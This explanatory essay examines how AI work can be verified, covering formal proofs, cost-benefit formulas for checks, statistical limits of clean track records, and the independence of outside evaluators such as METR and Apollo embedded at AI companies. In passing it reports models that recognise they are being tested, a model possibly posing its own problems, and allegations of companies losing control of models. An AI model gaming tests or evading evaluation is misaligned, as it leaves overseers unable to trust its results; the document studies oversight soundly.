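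Other mathematicians disagreed about the quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better, Infobae reports. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release day the start of a new era for mathematics. These first impressions don't show how many of the proofs are correct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that reviewing major results usually takes months or years.

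Reports conflict on whether anyone outside OpenAI has vouched for the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release confirmed them, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them.

Information Age reports that one mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about a prominent result, and it replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". That reply doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a weaker model may reject a proof it can't follow. The kernel is far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol at almost everything, but checking a formal version of the proof with the kernel would give much better evidence.

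OpenAI also controlled which results people saw. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This selection doesn't affect whether any particular proof is valid, but it does affect what readers can infer from the collection about the model's reliability. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. Some of the questions were so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, the model had some influence over what counted as success.

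### The specification gap

A *specification gap* is the difference between what a test or formal statement requires and what people want. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A kernel could have approved all ten proofs without revealing that the manager had misunderstood the label.

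The same gap limits formal checks on software. If the letting agency's model wrote both the formal specification and the program, both would contain its misreading of the contract, and the result would pass the kernel's check. Ghanem argues that mistakes in a specification pass every check on the finished product. He thinks formal proofs and other tools can catch the kinds of fault they cover, but that people must keep authority over the specification, and that whoever set the requirement should review it.

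A capable model can help narrow the gap by pointing out ambiguities or working through unusual cases. It might flag that it's unclear which day counts as the first, but the agency has to supply the answer.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some checks require no understanding of a system's method, because the checker only has to see the results. An amateur can tell which of two professional Go players is probably better by watching who wins. Similarly, a validator can compare a model's forecasts with later events, and a laboratory can test whether a compound works without knowing why the model suggested it.

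Detecting overconfidence takes many outcomes. Suppose a model puts a 90% probability on each of a series of unrelated events, but each event actually has an 80% chance of happening. After ten events, there is a 38% chance that nine or more will have happened, so the model's probabilities could easily look accurate. After 100 events, the chance that 90 or more will have happened is less than 1%, so the overconfidence will nearly always show.

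Checking a system against outcomes also takes time. Nobody can score a forecast about 2031 until 2031, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model. Waiting is also a poor way to check an irreversible decision. Before the letting agency installs its software, it needs to know whether the software might leak tenants' bank details.

Outcome tests can have specification gaps too. If the model chooses which events to forecast, it can pick easy ones, and if the company defines success afterwards, it can count failed forecasts as successes. Somebody else should set the questions and scoring rules in advance. Repeating an experiment may also produce the same wrong result if the second laboratory uses the same contaminated sample, so the model's critics should be able to obtain their own.

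### What the checker needs to control

A checker can be far less capable than the system it validates, as long as the system does not control the criterion. In an interactive proof, the verifier must choose random numbers that the prover can't predict. With a proof assistant, someone who understands the problem must approve the formal statement, even if a model drafted it. In a debate, the judge needs something she can check independently of both debaters, so a verified quotation is more useful to her than an eloquent argument.

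This means that somebody has to know what the question was, and for a research problem that may take an expert. But for the notice period, the letting agency needs only a clerk who has read the contract. Even if she can't write code, she can insist that the specification count from the day after the notice arrives, and leave the kernel to check the code against it.

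## When is an outside check worth its cost, and can a good record replace it?

A check is worth making only if it is expected to prevent more loss than it costs. The letting agency has to pay the clerk who reads its specification, and an expert who reviews a research paper costs much more. Here the system being checked is a model, and the company that uses it decides whether to pay for the check.

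For a single piece of work, the expected net value of a check is

p × q × L − c,

where p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, q is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L is the loss that catching it averts, and c is the cost of the check. Here are three invented cases:

| | p | q | L | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contract | 10% | 80% | $10,000 | $200 | $600 |
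| A new payment system | 2% | 40% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| A small change to that system | 0.1% | 40% | $100,000 | $5,000 | −$4,960 |

The model is a fifth as likely to make an error in the payment system as in the contract. A check on the payment system is also half as likely to catch an error and costs 25 times as much. But it is worth five times more because a hundred times as much money is at stake.

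In the third case, the company would pay $5,000 to prevent an expected loss of $40. At those rates of error and detection, the check would pay for itself only if an error could cost more than $12.5 million.

A falling error rate therefore doesn't settle whether to keep checking, because the stakes may rise faster than the error rate falls. People tend to give bigger jobs to models that have done well on small ones.

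### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores false alarms. Suppose the checker of the payment system wrongly rejects 5% of sound work, and each wrongful rejection costs the company $100,000 in delays. That adds an expected cost of 98% × 5% × $100,000, or $4,900, which turns the $3,000 gain into a $1,900 loss.

The formula also leaves out deterrence. If the payment system's developers know that an outsider will examine their work, they may take more care and halve the chance of an error from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would be $20,000 without the check and 1% × 60% × $1,000,000, or $6,000, with it. The check saves $14,000 and is worth $9,000 after its cost. But a manager who puts the current 1% into the formula will calculate that the check loses $1,000, and may cancel it. The developers' error rate could then go back up.

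For an outside check, p and q should describe the errors that remain after the company's own tests. An outsider who catches 80% of all errors adds nothing if the company has already caught the same ones.

Finally, somebody has to estimate p, usually by checking some of the work. A check can therefore be worth making for the information it provides, even when it finds nothing wrong.

### Why companies might use work they can't afford to check

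L depends on whose losses are counted. If an error in the payment system would cost the company $100,000 and its customers the other $900,000, the check is a net gain of $3,000 for the company and its customers combined. For the company alone it is a net loss of $4,200, so a company that considers only its own losses will skip it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy on many kinds of task.) They give each task two costs:

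cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate falls quickly as companies add computing power and collect data, but the cost to verify falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people. The feedback delay, which is the time an error takes to show, can range from milliseconds for some errors a compiler reports to years for a bad investment in a start-up. An experienced checker can often predict the outcome without waiting for it, but charges more. One who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

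In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company automates a task if an AI agent can do it for less than a person's wage, but it can verify the result only if its budget for checking covers the cost. They define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify, and they expect this gap to widen.

The gap between the share of tasks agents can cheaply do and the share people can afford to verify can understate the amount of unchecked work. Suppose agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Some of the tasks people can verify may be ones agents can't do cheaply. If only 40% of tasks are in both groups, agents can cheaply do another 30% that nobody can afford to check.

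Companies use this work anyway because they save the wages immediately, while much of the possible loss falls on other people or comes later. The work may also look fine. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden security flaw, and call the apparent value of such work "counterfeit utility". Checking the work with another AI model is cheap, but they warn that it gives false confidence if the two models share blind spots.

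In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini compares unchecked work to a debt that will eventually come due. Catalini does not think calls to use AI only to assist people will survive competition, so he would rather change companies' incentives and invest in tools for monitoring AI output.

### How far to trust the model

The model is theoretical, and one of its main conclusions, that human time limits verification, depends partly on how verification is defined. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only as long as nobody can reduce it to a measurement, so that it still needs human time. Once a program can do the check, such as by running a test on some code, they count it as execution. The kernel that checks a formal proof would presumably count as execution too.

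I think the model gives a good reason to expect that everything else will depend on the remaining human checks, but it doesn't show how many will remain. Its core version also takes companies' budgets for checking as given, although companies might spend more after a few expensive failures.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI increased the number of changes, as the model predicts. But quality there didn't drop suddenly, so the study doesn't confirm that hidden losses were building up.

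### Who will train the checkers?

Most experts learned their trade by doing the routine work that companies now give to AI. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". In their model, people build up experience through education and practice together, and lose it at a steady rate if they don't keep it up. If education and practice matter equally, experience grows in proportion to

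√(education × practice).

Cutting practice to a quarter halves this growth, and trainees would need four times as much education to make up for it. With no practice, no amount of education would help. Simulated practice can replace real work in the model, but it counts for less if it is unrealistic. The experts who remain also help automate their own jobs, because companies can use their corrections to train the next AI model.

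Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, makes the related argument that checkers need knowledge of their own. He distinguishes surface validation, which looks for obvious faults, from substantive validation, which requires knowing the subject. Anyone can see that a tenancy can't end on 31 February, but a checker has to know how the agency's contracts count the days to notice that 30 March should be 31 March. Lovett calls this dependence on independent knowledge the "Validation Tether".

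He compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A company that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings and can still hire experienced people that other companies trained. If every company does this, the supply of experts eventually shrinks. Companies never had to plan for that supply before, because they needed juniors to do the junior work and trained them in the process.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. Lovett estimates that today's experienced workers were trained 5 to 20 years ago, so if companies began cutting junior jobs in 2023, they might not run short of experts until between 2030 and 2045. He calls the loss of expertise across whole professions a prediction, and he assumes that AI will still need human oversight. A Brookings commentary similarly argues that today's productivity gains come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed.

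The employment figures are consistent with the start of such a decline. Lovett cites an analysis of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. But fewer junior jobs today don't prove that checkers will be worse later, and a study of Danish workers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI.

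Studies of skills provide more direct evidence. Lovett describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people did better at a task with AI help, but no better than others once the help was removed. He also cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who had begun using AI to examine the bowel became less accurate without it. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But in a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they had to engage actively with the AI's reasoning. How people use AI therefore seems to affect whether they lose their skills.

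Knowing the subject may not be enough, either. Sadki's *What is the Validation Tether?* describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI system's advice and followed it anyway. Sadki recommends planting realistic errors in the work that reviewers receive, then recording who notices them, who can explain them and who stops the work. This also estimates q directly. If reviewers stop 12 of 30 pieces with planted errors, q is roughly 40%, at least for errors of that kind.

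If Lovett and Catalini and colleagues are right, q will fall and c will rise as experts become scarcer. Companies using the formula would then check less, even though the work might be no safer.

### Trusting what nobody can inspect

A company could avoid much of this expense by relying on a model's record. People already trust instruments this way. A cook uses a kitchen scale without knowing how its sensor works, and would gain little from taking it apart. If a model has done a job correctly thousands of times, perhaps nobody needs to check the next result.

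Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a similar view of computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*, since simulations take too many steps for anyone to follow. They build on the work of Paul Humphreys, who called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified. No human could know all of this about a large simulation.

Their answer is *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require the person to have any reason to think so, which is how it ended up endorsing Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who uses a method to show that a simulation is reliable must be able to justify that method. They list four sources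 of evidence:

- **Verification and validation**, which includes testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis**, which looks for results that very different simulations have in common.
- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques used to build the simulation.
- **Expert knowledge** of the theory, the assumptions and the range in which the results should fall.

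They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5–10% more of the population affected. But both started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

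Durán and Formanek argue that because nobody can inspect all the steps of a simulation, evidence of its reliability must come from "procedures external to the simulation itself". Their theory is a reason not to insist on reading every step, but it still requires outside evidence. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more generally.

### Objections to relying on reliability

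Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering. He argues that people can find and correct errors in software built from well-designed parts. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details so that programmers can use one part of a program without knowing how it works inside. Newman's remedy seems even less promising for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

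Humphreys objects that a very reliable process can still make rare errors that are too serious to ignore. A face-recognition program might identify the right suspect 9,999 times out of 10,000 and send an innocent person to prison the other time. Few people would want a court to rely on it alone. The value formula helps explain why, because high reliability means only that p is small, and the case for a second check also depends on L.

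The people who use such a system also have duties to those it affects. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that they cannot assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

Requiring people to justify their methods also raises the question of where the checking stops, which Durán and Formanek admit they cannot answer. A cook can check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram bag of sugar and stop there, but many of the jobs people give to AI models have no known standard to check the results against.

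### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks, and an outside checker who would have noticed any failure finds none. The model's failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can get through 1,000 tasks by luck. To find how high the rate could reasonably be, set the chance of such a run to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.

This gives p ≈ 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% a 95% upper bound. For any large number n of clean trials, the bound is about 3 ÷ n, a result called the *rule of three*.

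The true rate may be far lower than 0.3%. But at 0.3%, a model used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the checker would need about three million trials without a failure.

Whether 1,000 trials are enough depends on how much an error could cost. For the small change to the payment system, even at a 0.3% chance of error, the $5,000 check would save only $120 on average, so the company can reasonably skip it. If an error could cost $10 million, the check would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.125%. The company would need about 2,400 trials without an error to rule out a rate that high, so 1,000 are not enough.

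The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. A set of 1,000 tests might consist of 20 situations, each worded in 50 slightly different ways. If the model handles every wording of a situation the same way, the company has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14%.

### New tasks, new versions and rare disasters

A record is most informative about tasks like those already in it. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a history of success in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. The same can happen within a single job. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks involved unusual contracts, the upper bound on the failure rate for unusual contracts is 26%, even though the record as a whole looks excellent. Similarly, if a model recognises tests, its test record may not apply to ordinary use.

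A good record can also lead people to give a system new tasks that the record doesn't cover. After its model goes a year without mistakes, the letting agency might use it for evictions as well as viewings, even though its record includes no evictions.

**Updates** weaken the inference from a good record because the next version is a different model. Suppose a company replaces its model every month and an outsider checks 1,000 tasks for each version. After three years without a failure, there are 36,000 clean trials. Only 1,000 of them tested the current version, and on those alone the upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.3%. The bound would be about 0.008% if all 36,000 counted.

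Trials of older versions are some evidence about the current one if the versions are similar. But to count them in full, the company must assume that no update made the model worse, which is one of the things it wanted to use the record to show. Durán and Formanek note that researchers eventually settle on a stable version of a simulation. A kitchen scale doesn't change much either, but the leading AI companies release new models every few months.

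Rare, large losses are the hardest to learn about from a record. Suppose each use of a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that costs the company $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000 per use, but about 90% of companies would get through 1,000 uses without such a mistake, and they might well conclude from their perfect record that they could stop checking.

A mistake may also have already happened without anybody knowing. Catalini and colleagues describe an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on a hidden risk, and looks brilliant by every available measure until the risk materialises. If the consequences of a bad decision take five years to appear, a two-year record is very weak evidence about them, however many decisions it contains.

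### Who keeps the score?

The calculation so far assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker notices only half of them, 1,000 trials with no recorded failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the checker notices one in ten, the bound is about 3%. Roxanne's log could not have recorded a failure at all, so she would have learned no more from ten thousand correct readings than from ten.

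So the scorer needs to get the right answers from a source other than the model, and the company should not be free to leave out cases that make the model look bad. If the company discards ten failures as "invalid runs" and publishes the remaining 1,000 successes, a failure rate of about 1% looks like a perfect record.

A record that somebody else has scored can still save a lot of money by justifying checks on a random sample of the work instead of all of it. At $5,000 a check, examining one piece of work in 50 costs an average of $100 per piece. The company shouldn't stop checking altogether, because it would no longer find out when a new version or a new kind of task had raised the failure rate. Sampling will also miss most individual errors, so it suits work where a single error is tolerable.

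The letting agency could have its clerk check one ordinary notice in fifty, working out the end date from the contract before she sees the program's answer. She should still check every notice that could lead to an eviction.

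## How independent are today's outside evaluators of AI companies?

In this section, the system being evaluated is the AI company, including how it trains, tests and monitors its models. The letting agency's clerk can check a notice because she has the contract, but anyone checking an AI company needs records that only the company holds, and the company decides who sees them.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and it could do serious harm in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testers can't learn much about these procedures by giving the model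 tasks. Test results are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem.

Apollo wants AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Apollo does this work itself, so it has a stake in the idea. The drawback is that the company sets the terms on which the evaluators enter.

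As with DeAngelo's auditors, an evaluator that finds more faults may still report fewer. For example, an embedded evaluator might find four times as many problems as a tester who has only the released model and publishes every finding. If the company lets the embedded evaluator publish only a fifth of its findings, the public will learn of fewer problems. The company still hears about every problem the evaluator finds and may fix them, so embedding can make a company safer even when the public learns less.

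Companies have reasons to want some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators may also work for a company's rivals, and they have their own security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a source in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said the secrets a company most wants to protect can also be the ones that matter for judging risk. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

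### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Before Anthropic embedded anyone, it let METR review its risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

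METR published two reviews of that section. The first covers the text Anthropic originally sent, and the second allows for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers rely on the first. This is sensible, because a review of only the corrected text would hide how much Anthropic had needed correcting.

METR read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, and made a criticism that no one could have made from the public version alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from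 the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR also ran a pilot in which it wrote the risk report itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR called the exercise an excellent step towards a kind of assessment others could repeat, but asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

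According to a reader's comment on that report, which cites a footnote, companies could leave the process silently at any time, METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. If that summary is fair, good results should be interpreted cautiously. For example, if ten companies join such a pilot and three leave because they expect to look bad, the published report will cover only the remaining seven, all of which look fairly good.

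### What evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI, which had tried a smaller pilot with METR and Redwood Research in the summer, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

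| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each organisation, for three weeks | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material on four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
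| Which staff they can question | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
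| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | No | Yes, and it can dispute them | Yes, and it can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The Straits Times reported the terms of the summer pilot. Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported the terms at Anthropic. The terms for Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's statement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

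In all three cases the company chose the evaluator. With the access they were given, outsiders still found weaknesses that the companies had missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer pilot, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published that summary.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in this tier, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

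OpenAI's other three agreements also differ a good deal:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether its models behave as intended. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reports.
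- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. I would class Goodfire as a supplier of safety research rather than a validator. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team whose findings go mainly to the company gives outsiders little basis for judging that company.

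### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. They may know that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, or that nobody trusted a certain test. An evaluator who can speak only to people the company picks may never learn this, even if everyone answers honestly.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that the monitoring had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

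Such a rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it lets the company decide how much weight to give a true statement, at least when the logs contain no evidence either way.

Employees' willingness to speak also depends on what they think will happen to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

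OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the four agreements the following month.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The two accounts may describe the same conduct, if the employees thought they were helping an evaluator and the company thought they were mishandling secrets. Either way, an employee who isn't sure which conversations with evaluators are allowed has good reason to avoid them all. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

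### What a redaction tells the reader

Whether an evaluator can disclose redactions affects how much anyone can learn from a clean report. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find something serious in 30, but the company removes the serious finding from 15 of those reports. If the evaluators can't mention the removals, readers see 85 reports that look equally clean, although 15 of them, or 18%, conceal a serious finding.

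If the evaluators mark every redaction, readers can trust the 70 unmarked clean reports and be suspicious of the other 15. But companies will also redact harmless trade secrets, so a mark often won't mean that anything alarming was removed. It therefore helps if the evaluator can say whether a redaction affects its conclusions, as Apollo Research can. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

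METR's first large study from inside Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is running at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

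METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Redactions can evidently remove much of the important evidence even under an arrangement that Anthropic says allows only narrow ones.

Readers must largely trust METR about why it reached its conclusion. They at least know this, whereas readers of the summer pilot's summary could not have known whether anything had been redacted. One disclosed reason for caution is that METR's estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate when based on Anthropic's models alone, but fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer.

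The study did little to test METR's freedom to publish, because Amodei had been warning publicly about the same acceleration since September. Some people drew conclusions from it that were less comfortable for Anthropic. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. A harder test will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic thinks is both wrong and damaging.

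### Has OpenAI kept its September promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-like access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a later and weaker commitment, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to access closer to what Altman promised.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, as well as choosing which staff they can speak to, and that the four assessors have very different terms. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR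 had proposed.

OpenAI says it tailors access to each assessment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished models, and that this lets them find failures OpenAI had not anticipated. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

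I think the critics are right about the pledge. An employee studying a safety problem can trace it through another team's records, while Apollo has access only for agreed claims, models and periods. But the terms are better than the summer pilot's in one important way, because Apollo can tell the public what it could not see.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main national commitment in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR also points out that evaluators have no uniform rules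 to rely on when they negotiate with much more powerful companies.

California has laws on independent verification organisations and on a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois has an audit requirement that starts in 2028. Buyers can use a registry to see who claims to be an auditor, and a state can remove bad auditors from it if the law allows. But a registry doesn't assign auditors to companies, so a developer could still pick the most lenient registered auditor.

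These state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would override significant parts of state law.

The European Union has a code of practice that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders of their choosing evaluate models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

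Article 92 of the AI Act provides more independence by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission chooses the evaluator and can fine a company that refuses access, and the company can't simply end the arrangement. But the power is optional, so its value depends on how often the Commission uses it and whether it can find enough experts.

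Lawsuits are another way for outsiders to evaluate AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of its models in dozens of incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand documents and question witnesses OpenAI did not select. This is slow and starts after the damage, but it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### How far outside are they?

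METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to financial independence. For the acceleration study, METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power, which is a smaller concern than a fee. Goodfire is the least financially independent of the group if the report of an attempted purchase is right, because its owners know that the company they are studying might pay billions for Goodfire.

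A company can also withhold access. METR could survive without Anthropic's fees, but it needs access from Anthropic to do this kind of work. An evaluator that fears losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor that fears losing a client.

This is why none of the company arrangements provides full **organisational independence**. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings a month after the essay appeared, but the objection still applies because a company can end an arrangement without a veto. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

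Still, the arrangements differ. In its work at Anthropic, METR can publish unwelcome findings, subject to redactions. Apollo can do so too, but OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo meets. Transluce depends on OpenAI's approval for its sources, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish at all. METR's new work at OpenAI is harder to judge because OpenAI has described METR's access only in general terms.

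METR, at least, does better on **control of the criteria**. Its acceleration study relied partly on Anthropic's own version of a public index of AI capability, which could have let the company choose the measure. But METR varied the analysis and reported the full range of results, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. At OpenAI, METR can decide what to look for, though only within one training run. Apollo must stick to its four claims. They address good questions, including whether training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards, but Apollo can't investigate problems that fall outside them.

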